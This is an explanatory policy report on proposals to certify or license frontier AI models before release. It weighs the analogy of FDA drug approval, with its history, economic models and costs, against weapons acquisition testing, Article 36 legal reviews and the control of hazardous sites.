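# Certifying AI models before release: the drug and weapons analogies, and the case against licensing

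## What would it mean to certify an AI model before release?

Proposals to certify AI models before release would require developers of the most capable models to convince a government, or a body it accredits, that each model meets stated requirements before outsiders can use it. Most of these proposals borrow from either the approval of new medicines, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles in the United States, or the control of weapons, nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. Opponents argue that licensing would not work as intended or would cause harm of its own, and many would put technical standards and security research first.

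A certification rule must specify who has to provide evidence about a model before release, what that evidence must show, who reviews it, and what happens if it is inadequate. No US federal law requires an evaluation of a model's risks before release, as the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, points out in presenting its draft law, the *AI Threat Prevention Act* (2026). The decision to release a model therefore legally belongs to its developer. Proposals differ mainly in how much of that decision they would transfer to someone else.

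### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, add that these models are usually expensive to develop, can be used for harm as well as good, and pose risks to society beyond the individual user. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so drafters often use a compute threshold instead, which covers models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A Senate bill of September 2025 set the threshold at 10^26 operations, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

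"Release" also needs a definition. The July 2026 text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, instead uses "deploy", which it defines as making a frontier model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders access to the model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count. On this wording, use by the developer's own staff does not count either.

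An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A tester might check whether the model can guide a novice through growing a pathogen, or whether it tries to copy itself to another machine. A standard is an agreed written specification of how something must be built, measured or tested. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms*, a 2017 law-review article, gives a sample standard for self-driving cars, under which the software must have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million vehicle miles, with 95% statistical confidence. Tutt took the 1.13 figure from American road deaths in 2012. An evaluation would measure the car's accident rate, which could then be compared with the standard to decide whether the car passes.

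Certification is a formal finding, by a government or an accredited body, that a product meets stated requirements. A company can seek it even when no law requires it. A licence is official permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal, and it may apply to a developer, a model, a training run or an export.

Carpenter and Ezell use the term "approval regulation" for what the FDA does with drugs. The regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to permit or forbid the next step, such as sale. Many rules have only one of these parts. A government can require tests but never rule on the results, or it can restrict entry to a market without asking for any tests.

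### From voluntary testing to licensing

Suppose a company called Larkfield has finished training a frontier model, Heron. Heron can write software, answer questions about biology and work unattended for days. Larkfield's staff have tested it and want to put it on sale next month.

Under voluntary testing, Larkfield may lend Heron to government testers before the launch. In the United States, the testers would probably come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and helps to write standards. They tell Larkfield what they found, but Larkfield can still launch on the planned day. President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models shortly before Roll Call published *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) in early June. These reviews may not be entirely voluntary in practice,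 since a developer that sells to the government may not feel free to decline. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed how voluntary the reviews can be among the unsettled questions.

Under mandatory disclosure, Larkfield must publish, or file with an agency, an account of how it tested Heron and what it found. Nobody rules on whether the findings are good enough, so a frank report of an alarming result would satisfy the law. California has a statute of this type, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reviews its first year. A federal bill of March 2026 would make developers of the largest models publish information about how they train them, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*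 (2026). Tutt describes a spectrum of such duties, from a cursory account that a small group of outside experts sees after a delay of years to a thorough one that the public sees at once.

In an independent audit, outsiders check whether a developer follows a rule or its own safety plan, but they cannot forbid release. Suppose Larkfield promises in its plan to hold back any model that gives a novice real help with a pathogen. The auditors read the test logs, interview staff and find that the team skipped the pathogen test on Heron. Larkfield can still sell Heron after they report this, though its directors and insurers, and perhaps a court, will have the report. An audit against a company's own plan can be no stricter than the plan. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for mandatory independent audits together with binding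 safety standards set by the government.

With certification against a standard, someone other than Larkfield decides in advance what requirements Heron must meet. The standard might cap the share of dangerous requests that the model fulfils and prescribe how the company protects the model's trained parameters from theft. An accredited laboratory runs the tests, and Heron gets the certificate if it passes. How much this constrains Larkfield depends on the law, which could require the certificate for all sales, require it only for sales to government, or leave it as a mark that customers look for. The European Union's AI Act is similar. Carpenter and Ezell note that it requires an assessment of conformity with standards before high-risk uses of AI begin, and they distinguish this from approval regulation.

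The weak point of certification is the standard. Tutt could take a death rate from road statistics because a self-driving car has one job, but Heron has thousands, so whoever writes its standard must choose which of them to test. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, examined the drug model in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) and warned of "check-box certification", which could distract from the enforcement powers that agencies already have.

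Approval with a veto replaces the fixed list with officials' judgement. Larkfield submits a file of evidence, including tests that the regulator told it to run, and officials decide whether the evidence as a whole justifies release. They can refuse, ask for more work or attach conditions. Tutt gives the example of a driving algorithm that the agency approves only for highway cruise control. The regulator might allow sales of Heron to vetted businesses but withhold it from the general public. This discretion lets officials act on a hazard that no standard covers, but Larkfield cannot know beforehand how much evidence will be enough.

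The veto also changes how firms behave long before the decision. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a regulator will usually want more proof than the firm would ask of itself, so the firm tests more and follows the regulator's methods more closely. Most of the system's cost comes from those experiments, and little from the ruling. A firm with more products on the way has another reason to behave well, because it will face the same officials again. The AI Now Institute contrasts this with fines, which rich technology companies can budget for each year.

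Licensing developers or training runs would apply even earlier. Larkfield would need permission before it trained Heron, or before it did any frontier work, and could lose that permission over poor security even if Heron had passed every test. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a regulator might want to intervene this early because thieves can copy an unreleased model, whereas there is little risk that someone will seize and use a drug that failed in trials. A law that covered only deployment, as the FRONTIER Act text defines the term, would also not apply to Heron while only Larkfield's employees were using it.

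The order of strictness is only approximate, because a developer's licence with light conditions could burden Larkfield less than a demanding certification standard. Legislatures also combine these instruments, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that approval regulation commonly exists alongside liability law and other forms of control.

### Drugs and weapons

People who compare Heron to a drug think of it as a product. Certifying it would mean weighing its benefits and harms to users to decide whether it is safe and useful enough to sell. The agency Tutt proposed would have approved an algorithm once its maker showed that it was safe and effective for its intended use and that satisfactory measures would prevent harmful misuse. The maker could then sell it within the limits of its approval.

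The weapons comparison treats Heron as a dangerous possession, so the rules would cover who may hold it, how they must guard it, and to whom they may pass it on. Proof that Heron works well would not entitle a company to hold it, just as proof that enriched uranium works well in reactors does not entitle a shop to stock it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper that takes this view, proposes that government agencies sort AI models into hazard levels, with required safeguards for each, as the US Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities. It also proposes that federal examiners work inside the companies while they build the models.

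The two comparisons would lead officials to examine different things at Larkfield. A regulator modelled on the FDA would want trial results showing, for example, how often Heron gives bad medical advice and what good it does. A regulator from nuclear security would ask where the trained parameters are, which employees can copy them and whether foreign customers will get access. That last concern falls under export control, law that requires a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign nationals. If Larkfield planned to make Heron an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, the second regulator would see this as giving it to everyone, and good average results for users would not reassure them much. The two approaches overlap, since Tutt's drug-style agency would also have looked at misuse.

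### Origins of the idea

The drug version came first. Tutt, a lawyer at the US Justice Department writing in a personal capacity, proposed it in a March 2016 blog post, *An FDA for Algorithms*, and developed it in the following year's article. Tutt was thinking mostly of self-driving cars, stock-trading programs and software that screens job applicants. Tutt argued that nobody can reliably predict or explain how machine-learning systems fail, so courts would struggle to assign blame afterwards. The post reserved pre-market trials for especially complex algorithms in applications that could threaten health and safety. The article lists a range of regulatory powers, from setting standards through disclosure and third-party certification to approval, the most aggressive. Tutt also sketched a five-level scale of algorithms under which most software would face no scrutiny. The top two levels were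 for systems that could pass for human in conversation and systems that could improve themselves.

The idea was discussed mostly by academics until ChatGPT drew public attention to general-purpose models. On 16 May 2023 a Senate subcommittee heard three witnesses, and the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), contains both analogies. Senator Josh Hawley wondered whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. Senator Lindsey Graham observed that nobody can just build a nuclear power plant, and wanted an agency that could issue and revoke AI licences.

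Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed three of the regimes together: an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", a set of safety standards with tests that a model must pass before deployment, and audits by independent experts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before widespread deployment. He also wanted money for AI safety research and a system of post-market monitoring, which means collecting evidence of harm after a product is on sale, with power to change its label or withdraw it. He thought a developer should have to argue that the benefits outweigh the harms before getting a licence.

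Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed. Montgomery wanted rules for particular high-risk uses of AI, enforced by existing regulators, and saw no need for a new agency. The agreement between Altman and Marcus was also narrower than it sounded. When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cover such a vast technology, Altman answered that the scheme was meant for the approach of artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and not for what models could do at the time.

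Senators Richard Blumenthal and Hawley, who had led the hearing, announced a legislative framework on 8 September 2023 (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023). The text from Blumenthal's office would have made companies register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. A licence would have required developers to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The text did not require the body to find each model safe, so the scheme was closer to licensing Larkfield than to certifying Heron. As in weapons regulation, the framework included export controls, in this case on advanced models and hardware. It also called for strict conflict-of-interest rules to prevent regulatory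 capture, in which regulation is bent to serve the firms it regulates.

Opposition formed just as early. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson attacked the whole approach in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. The AI Now Institute quotes them as calling the approach a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation".

Congress did not enact the framework, but the idea regained prominence in 2026. In October, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for an FDA-style approval system, according to Shibu (2026) in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. Hinton estimated that satisfying the FDA about a new drug costs around a billion dollars and thought AI companies should have to spend at least as much, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). By early December, there were three bills or drafts in Congress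 that would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, single out Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, under which a developer in Larkfield's position could not release an advanced model until the regulator had approved it.

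## How does drug approval work, and what has it cost and saved?

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States needs the FDA's permission before testing it on people and again before selling it. The company designs and pays for the trials in between, which take years, and the agency follows the results.

### One medicine, from animals to pharmacies

Suppose a small company has a molecule that lowers blood pressure in rats. The company first gives animals rising doses to find out what harm the drug does. It then files an Investigational New Drug application with the animal results, a description of how the drug is made, and a plan for each human study. According to *Step 3*, the FDA's patient guide to clinical research, a review team that includes a physician, a statistician and a chemist has 30 days to look at the file. The team can impose a clinical hold, which delays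 or stops a trial, if the study would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk or the investigators are unqualified. Holds are rare. More often the agency sends comments, and the company can ignore its suggestions as long as the trial meets federal standards.

Human testing then runs through three phases. The figures below are the typical ones in the FDA's guide.

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
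|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 people, often healthy | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Gather more safety data and design the next trials | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Find out whether the drug helps, and look for less common side effects | 25–30% |

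Multiplied together, these rates leave six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human testing.

If the blood-pressure pill is one of them, the company submits a new drug application with the trial results, manufacturing data and a proposed label. FDA reviewers can approve it, turn it down, or ask the company to answer questions from the existing data or run further studies, according to Biotility, a training centre at the University of Florida. The company may then do the extra work, appeal or give up.

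Approval leaves some questions open because even a large trial includes far fewer people than will eventually take the drug. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of finding no cases. The FDA therefore relies on monitoring after the drug goes on sale. It can change the label or withdraw the drug, and Carpenter and Ezell note that officials can also order further trials (Phase 4) and inspect factories.

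### Three laws and the disasters behind them

Before 1938, a company could sell a new drug without government approval, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Congress had passed the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 after journalists exposed quack medicines and filthy food factories, but the act only let officials police what sellers claimed about their ingredients. In the 1930s, FDA staff assembled an exhibition of harmful or worthless products that were legal to sell. It included a useless diabetes cure, an eyelash dye that blinded at least one woman, and a radium tonic that slowly killed the people who drank it, according to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history. A bill to replace the 1906 law sat in Congress for five years.

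In 1937, a Tennessee company wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, that children would take. It dissolved the drug in a toxic relative of antifreeze and sold the mixture untested, which was legal. The mixture killed 71 adults and 34 children. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act followed in June 1938 and required manufacturers to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. The review was still fairly light. The economist Peltzman (1973) points out in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that the agency had at most 180 days to refuse an application, so a drug could go on sale if officials did nothing.

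The 1962 amendments grew out of hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver began in 1959 into charges that drug companies patented minor variants of old drugs, exaggerated their effects and sold them at high prices. The bill might well have failed without thalidomide, a drug that caused severe deformities in the babies of European mothers who took it. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the 1938 law, but some American doctors had received it for experimental use, which the law barely regulated. The amendments made companies prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, removed the 180-day limit and gave the FDA control over human trials.

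The thalidomide disaster was a good reason to review drug safety and supervise trials, but the requirement to prove effectiveness, which has since shaped the whole industry, mainly addressed Kefauver's older complaint about wasted money.

### Why a veto makes companies produce evidence

Carpenter and Ezell's claim that companies test more when a regulator can say no rests partly on two mathematical models by Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) presents the later model, in which a company knows more about its product than the regulator does, though both see the result of every experiment. The company profits from anything it can sell, but the regulator wants only products above a certain quality. At each step the company can submit the product, pay for another experiment or withdraw.

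Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a drug's quality is the share of patients it helps, and the regulator requires an estimate of at least 32%. The company's private knowledge is equivalent to a trial in which three of ten patients improved if the drug is strong, or two of ten if it is weak, so its own estimate is 30% or 20%. The regulator doesn't know which, but would refuse the drug untested in either case. If the company then tests the drug on one more patient, who improves, the estimate rises to 4 in 11 (36%) for the strong drug but only 3 in 11 (27%) for the weak one. The weak drug needs a second success to reach 4 in 12 (33%). Without the veto, the company would have sold either drug and avoided paying for the tests.

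Owners of weak drugs may also apply after a single success, hoping for approval. If weak drugs are common, the regulator's best strategy in the model is to reject some of these applications at random, often enough to deter owners from submitting weak drugs early. It will therefore make both Type I errors, which Carpenter and Ting define as approving a bad product, and Type II errors, which they define as rejecting or delaying a good one. Although the regulator can deter owners from submitting the worst products, it cannot reliably screen out those that fall just short of its standard.

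In practice, too, companies do most of the sorting before officials decide anything. Carpenter and Ting had reliable records for 16,723 drugs that companies had tested on people over about 30 years. The companies had submitted only 2,789 of them for approval, or one in six, which is a higher share than the FDA's rough percentages suggest. The count does not isolate the effect of the veto, since companies also drop drugs that would not make money.

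*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) presents the earlier model, which deals with the timing of approval. Officials guard a reputation for protecting the public, and withdrawing a drug they once approved damages it, so they treat approval as hard to reverse. Waiting therefore has value, as with a financial option. A sensible regulator waits until the gain from approving a drug exceeds the value of what it could still learn, even if the drug's expected benefit already exceeds its expected danger. The value of learning more shrinks as evidence comes in. Pressure from organised patients shortens the wait. Familiarity with the company also shortens it, even if the company has a below-average safety record, because officials are less uncertain about it. Large firms can therefore get faster decisions without having captured the regulator.

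Carpenter and Ting's model predicts that, among large firms, the bigger ones will have more bad approvals when development was short and fewer when it was long. They tested this on 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985, measuring error by how much the FDA later had to add to the label. Most results fit the prediction, but the clearest result for short development came from 18 drugs and disappeared when they widened the group to 34. This modestly supports a theory about where errors fall, but does not directly measure how much extra testing a veto causes. Both models also assume that the regulator can watch the experiments, which is reasonable for registered drug trials but less obviously so for AI.

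The AI Now Institute considers producing evidence a large part of the FDA's purpose. Its report cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Doctors, insurers and rival researchers can use that knowledge whether or not the drug is approved.

### A worked example of delay against harm

Requiring approval before release delays good products as well as bad ones. Suppose a safe product yields benefits of 10 a year for five years, or 50 in all. One product in ten yields no benefit and does harm H, measured in the same units. A one-year test blocks 80% of the harmful products and 10% of the safe ones.

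If every product goes straight to market, the average result per product is

0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × H = 45 − 0.1H.

With the test, a safe product has only four years left in which to be useful, and only nine in ten safe products get through. One harmful product in five still slips past. The average result is

0.9 × 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 0.2 × H = 32.4 − 0.02H.

The gate reduces benefits by 12.6, of which 9 comes from the year's delay and 3.6 from safe products that never reach anyone. It prevents harm of 0.08H, where H is the damage a harmful product does. The harm prevented exceeds the benefits lost only if H is above 157.5, which is more than three times the good a safe product does over its whole life.

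The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If the test took six months, the threshold would fall to about 107. If it took a year but caught only 40% of harmful products, the threshold would double to 315. It would also double if regulators could spot a harmful product after release and withdraw it in time to prevent half the damage. If only one product in a hundred were harmful, H would have to exceed about 1,730, so requiring a test before release to prevent rare failures makes sense only if those failures are very bad.

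The sum also treats the supply of products as fixed, but requiring approval can change it. In Carpenter and Ting's model, the prospect of a veto discourages companies from submitting bad products, which counts in favour of requiring approval. But an expensive test also discourages companies from developing good ones.

### What the 1962 law cost

Peltzman tried to measure that second effect. From 1951 to 1962, American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year, meaning drugs with a single active formula that nobody had marketed before. From 1963 to 1970, the average was 16.1. To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, Peltzman fitted an equation to data from 1948–62, using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed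 the whole shortfall of 25 a year to the amendments.

A fall in the number of new drugs does no harm if the missing drugs would have been useless. To test this, Peltzman used prescription sales to estimate how much consumers valued new drugs before and after 1962, and checked his estimates against experts' ratings. He found that patients lost far more in benefits from effective drugs than they saved by not buying ineffective ones. The net cost was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

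Economists have discussed the estimate since McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on it. One reason for caution is that drug introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's equation accounts for that drop, but it rests on 15 annual observations, and the forecast for the 1960s assumes that the same relationships would have held. If chemists were running out of easy discoveries, the estimate would overstate the law's effect.

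The same shortage of ideas would have affected British chemists, so it cannot easily explain why American drug introductions fell relative to Britain's. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of a little more than half. Two years is a short baseline, but Peltzman argues that the comparison, if anything, understates the damage, because British firms also sold in America and would have dropped some drugs that could not cover the cost of American approval.

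It seems likely to us readers of the figures today that the amendments did reduce innovation substantially.

The 5–10% figure is much less reliable as a measure of drug approval in general. Peltzman left the amendments' effects on safety for a separate study, and he compared the amendments with the 1938 system, under which the FDA already reviewed safety before sale. The paper therefore estimates the cost of adding a proof-of-effectiveness requirement to an existing review.

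*Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, applies the same kind of accounting to recent changes. After Congress renewed the law on generic drug fees in 2017, regulatory barriers fell, more generic manufacturers entered the market and prices dropped. This discouraged some innovation, but consumers gained more than they lost. The paper estimates that the net benefits of accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 were far larger, and unprecedented. A pandemic is the extreme case of the worked example because each month of delay loses an enormous benefit.

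### Deaths from approving and deaths from waiting

The best-known Type I error is Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004 after a trial in patients with colon polyps showed that those who took it had heart attacks and strokes at twice the rate of those who did not. David Graham, an FDA epidemiologist, estimated that between 1999 and 2003 it caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths that similar drugs would not have caused.

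Critics of the FDA answer with the example of beta-blockers, heart drugs that reached American patients late. William Wardell, a physician, estimated that the delay of one, alprenolol, caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting find this plausible but note that Wardell used no rigorous statistical method and that they know of no one who has replicated the result. Deaths from a drug's absence are generally hard to count because there is no list of the people it would have saved, whereas investigators can count the patients who took Vioxx and had heart attacks. Carpenter and Ting gave up on counting wrongful rejections because most drugs that succeed abroad eventually win American approval, and there is no record of the value of a drug that every country wrongly rejected.

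Faster review offers a partial test of whether delay makes drugs safer. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay a fee with each application. The FDA agreed to spend the money on 600 more examiners and to review 90% of standard new drugs within 12 months and 90% of priority drugs within six. Review times fell appreciably, but the time companies spent on trials did not. Carpenter and Ting examined whether drugs submitted after 1992 were more likely to be withdrawn later in at least one developed country. They split the drugs into four groups by company size and development time. In one group of 151 drugs, withdrawals were about 13 percentage points less common after the change. They found no statistically reliable difference in the other three groups.

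So faster review did not obviously let in more bad drugs, at least on this measure. But the newer drugs had had less time for problems to appear, and other things changed in the same years. The result also comes from a larger staff reviewing the same evidence faster, so it doesn't show what happens when a regulator asks for less evidence or loses its reviewers. The FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, after a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

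### How much proof is enough?

The right amount of proof probably depends on the disease. A patient with a fatal illness and no treatment loses much more if a good drug is delayed than if a poor one is approved. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed these two errors against the burden of each disease. The conventional standard gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. They calculated that regulators should accept a chance of about 25% for pancreatic cancer but only 1 to 2% for prostate cancer, which kills a smaller share of the people who have it. By their figures, the FDA is too strict with drugs for pancreatic cancer and too lax with drugs for prostate cancer. The exact percentages would change with how one weighs side effects against lost years of life, but the case against a single threshold would still hold.

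FDA officials already vary their practice somewhat. Carpenter and Ting cite earlier work by Carpenter, which found that the FDA approves drugs faster for diseases with longer hospital stays.

The agency has also lowered its general requirement. It interpreted "substantial evidence" in the 1962 law as two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to the health news outlet STAT, and a 1997 law allowed it to accept one trial with supporting evidence. In February 2026 two of its leaders, Prasad and Makary (2026), announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial would be the default. By their figures, if companies tested 10,000 inert substances, requiring one trial would wrongly favour 250 of them, and requiring two would wrongly favour about 6. They argue that companies no longer test inert substances, because researchers now usually know how a drug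 is meant to work and can check whether it does so in the body. They add that a badly designed trial misleads however often it is repeated. Dropping one pivotal trial saves $30 million to $150 million and perhaps years.

They are right that the design of trials matters as much as their number. But by the FDA's figures, 70–75% of drugs that enter Phase 3 do not move on, even though each had a plausible mechanism and had survived two earlier phases. Some fail for commercial reasons or because of side effects, but biological plausibility still seems too weak a filter to support their argument. A lot will depend on how demanding officials are about the supporting evidence.

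The new default partly formalises what the FDA was already doing. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one. Former senior FDA officials nevertheless objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). In September 2026 the agency also launched a pilot programme that pairs drugmakers with research institutions to start human testing sooner (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*).

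### After approval

Prasad and Makary pair the lower requirement with a promise to collect robust data on drugs and devices already on sale. Such data are needed. Of the 196 drugs in Carpenter and Ting's older sample, half later needed serious label revisions. Of 1,071 drugs the FDA approved from 1984 onwards, 6.1% were later withdrawn in at least one developed country.

The FDA's record is weaker after approval than before it. The AI Now Institute argues that the agency's leverage peaks just before a drug enters the market, when the company still needs approval, and drops sharply afterwards. Doctors can also stop prescribing a drug and insurers can stop paying for it, but they too depend on someone producing the evidence. Companies often promise further studies as part of an approval and then have little reason to hurry, since a bad result could hurt sales. In one count of 85 such commitments,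 companies had met 26 after five years.

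## How are weapons and other dangerous technologies controlled?

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a medicine to the public. The government is usually the customer for weapons, and it also owns many of the sites that hold nuclear material, so it has means of control that a drug regulator lacks. Regulating AI "like a weapon" can mean at least four different systems.

| System | What officials certify | Who decides | Main evidence | Sanction |
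|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition testing | The weapon works in combat and matches the contract | The defence ministry that is buying it | Field trials and factory inspections | Refusal to buy, rejected deliveries, a lower price |
| Legal review | Use of the weapon would not break international law | The state that wants the weapon | Technical data and test results | The state gives up or restricts the weapon |
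| Graded hazard control | A site's safeguards match the danger of what it holds | A nuclear or health agency | Inventories, accident analyses, inspections | Fines, closure, loss of permission |
| Control of possession and transfer | A recipient is acceptable, or nuclear material is where its owner says it is | An export agency or international inspectors | Details of the item, buyer and use; material accounts | Refusal, prosecution, referral to the UN Security Council |

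### Testing weapons before buying them

Suppose the US Army wants a missile that can destroy a tank four kilometres away. It sets requirements for range, accuracy and reliability, and a contractor builds prototypes. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes the tests that follow. In developmental testing, the contractor and the government look for faults in the design. In operational testing, the government checks whether the weapon is effective and suitable under realistic conditions. Live-fire testing measures how well the weapon destroys targets and, for something like a tank, how well it survives being hit.

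*Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the federal law on the armed forces, sets the rules for major weapons programmes. Until operational testing is complete, the Pentagon may order only a small first batch, partly to supply weapons for the tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) must approve the test plan in writing. The contractor's employees can take part only in jobs they would also do in combat, and computer simulation alone does not count as a test. The Director then reports whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is fit for combat. The Director must send the same report to the Secretary of Defense and Congress's defence committees, and the Pentagon cannot approve full production until the committees have it.

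Officials have to wait for the Director's report before they buy the missile, but the Director cannot veto the purchase, even if the report is bad. In this respect, weapons testing is a weaker control than drug approval.

Good prototypes do not guarantee good missiles from the production line, so the Defense Contract Management Agency also stations inspectors in weapons plants. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* cites this arrangement as a precedent for AI. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Government Contract Quality Assurance* (2026) allows inspection at any stage of manufacture, including at subcontractors' plants. If the missiles do not meet the contract, the contracting officer should reject them, usually after giving the company a chance to fix them at its own expense. The officer can accept seriously defective missiles for reasons such as urgency, but only after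 considering technical advice that they are safe and will serve their purpose. The government then gets a lower price or some other compensation.

### One failure and one success

The F-35 fighter shows how little a critical report can matter if it arrives late. The Pentagon approved full production in March 2024, nine years after the aircraft entered service and a month after its own testers had reported serious shortcomings, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Report Noted F-35 Deficiencies*. In the annual report of DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, the Director says the results informed the decision on what had become a $2 trillion programme. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, published by POGO, a group that monitors government waste, treats the decision as a mistake that the law allowed. The tests found the problems, but by then a refusal would have disrupted production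 of an aircraft that squadrons had flown for years, and it is hard to imagine any official doing that.

In June 2025, the Air Force dropped 14 GBU-57s, 30,000-pound bombs for destroying bunkers, on Iranian underground nuclear facilities. It was the bomb's first publicly reported combat use. *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes the testers' report that the bombs "guided accurately to their aimpoints, and functioned as intended". DOT&E then took the bomb off its oversight list. A weapon under DOT&E's oversight therefore worked, though it might also have worked with less testing. The M16 rifle, which predates DOT&E, is a rough comparison. POGO notes that troops received it without adequate testing and that it failed in combat.

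GAO found that 79 major weapons programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver their first usable capability. Programme managers often blame delays on problems that testers discover. GAO mostly sides with the testers, and traces the delays to optimistic plans that fail when the weapon is tested.

The testers' independence is also fragile, because they work for the department whose purchases they judge. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts at DOT&E. GAO's second *Weapon Systems Testing* report (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts that month, 30 in June and 45 the following January. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 within a year, although GAO says several factors contributed.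 By February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route, and its staff warned that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

### Legal review of new weapons

Before the Army's missile reaches soldiers, lawyers also have to consider whether using it would be legal. The international rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

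Each state reviews its own weapons. It can assign the review to a standing committee, an ad hoc group or a single official, and even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser might do it, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026). The reviewers need enough technical knowledge to interpret ballistics data, test results and studies of the weapon's effects on health and the environment. They check the weapon against Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and every other rule of international law that binds their state.

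A bullet designed to leave fragments invisible to X-rays would fail outright in a state that has joined the treaty against such weapons. An air-dropped firebomb might pass with a restriction, because a related treaty forbids using it against military targets among concentrations of civilians. The missile would probably pass, with instructions about where soldiers may fire it.

More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to review new weapons. Others may do so in secret. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the process in nine countries, based on the authorities' answers to a questionnaire. One is the United States, which has not joined the Protocol but reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Its lawyers also check planned modifications to existing weapons, according to the U.S.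 government's *33rd IC US Pledge Report* (2024).

Article 36 provides for no inspector and no penalty. According to guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), other parties can ask about a state's review procedures. But the state that wants the weapon decides whether it is lawful. A government that takes the duty seriously could still learn a good deal from a review, but the review seems close to useless as a check on a government that doesn't.

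### Grading sites by hazard

Officials regulate nuclear sites and biological laboratories because the material there can endanger everyone nearby. They assess how dangerous the material is and require safeguards to match.

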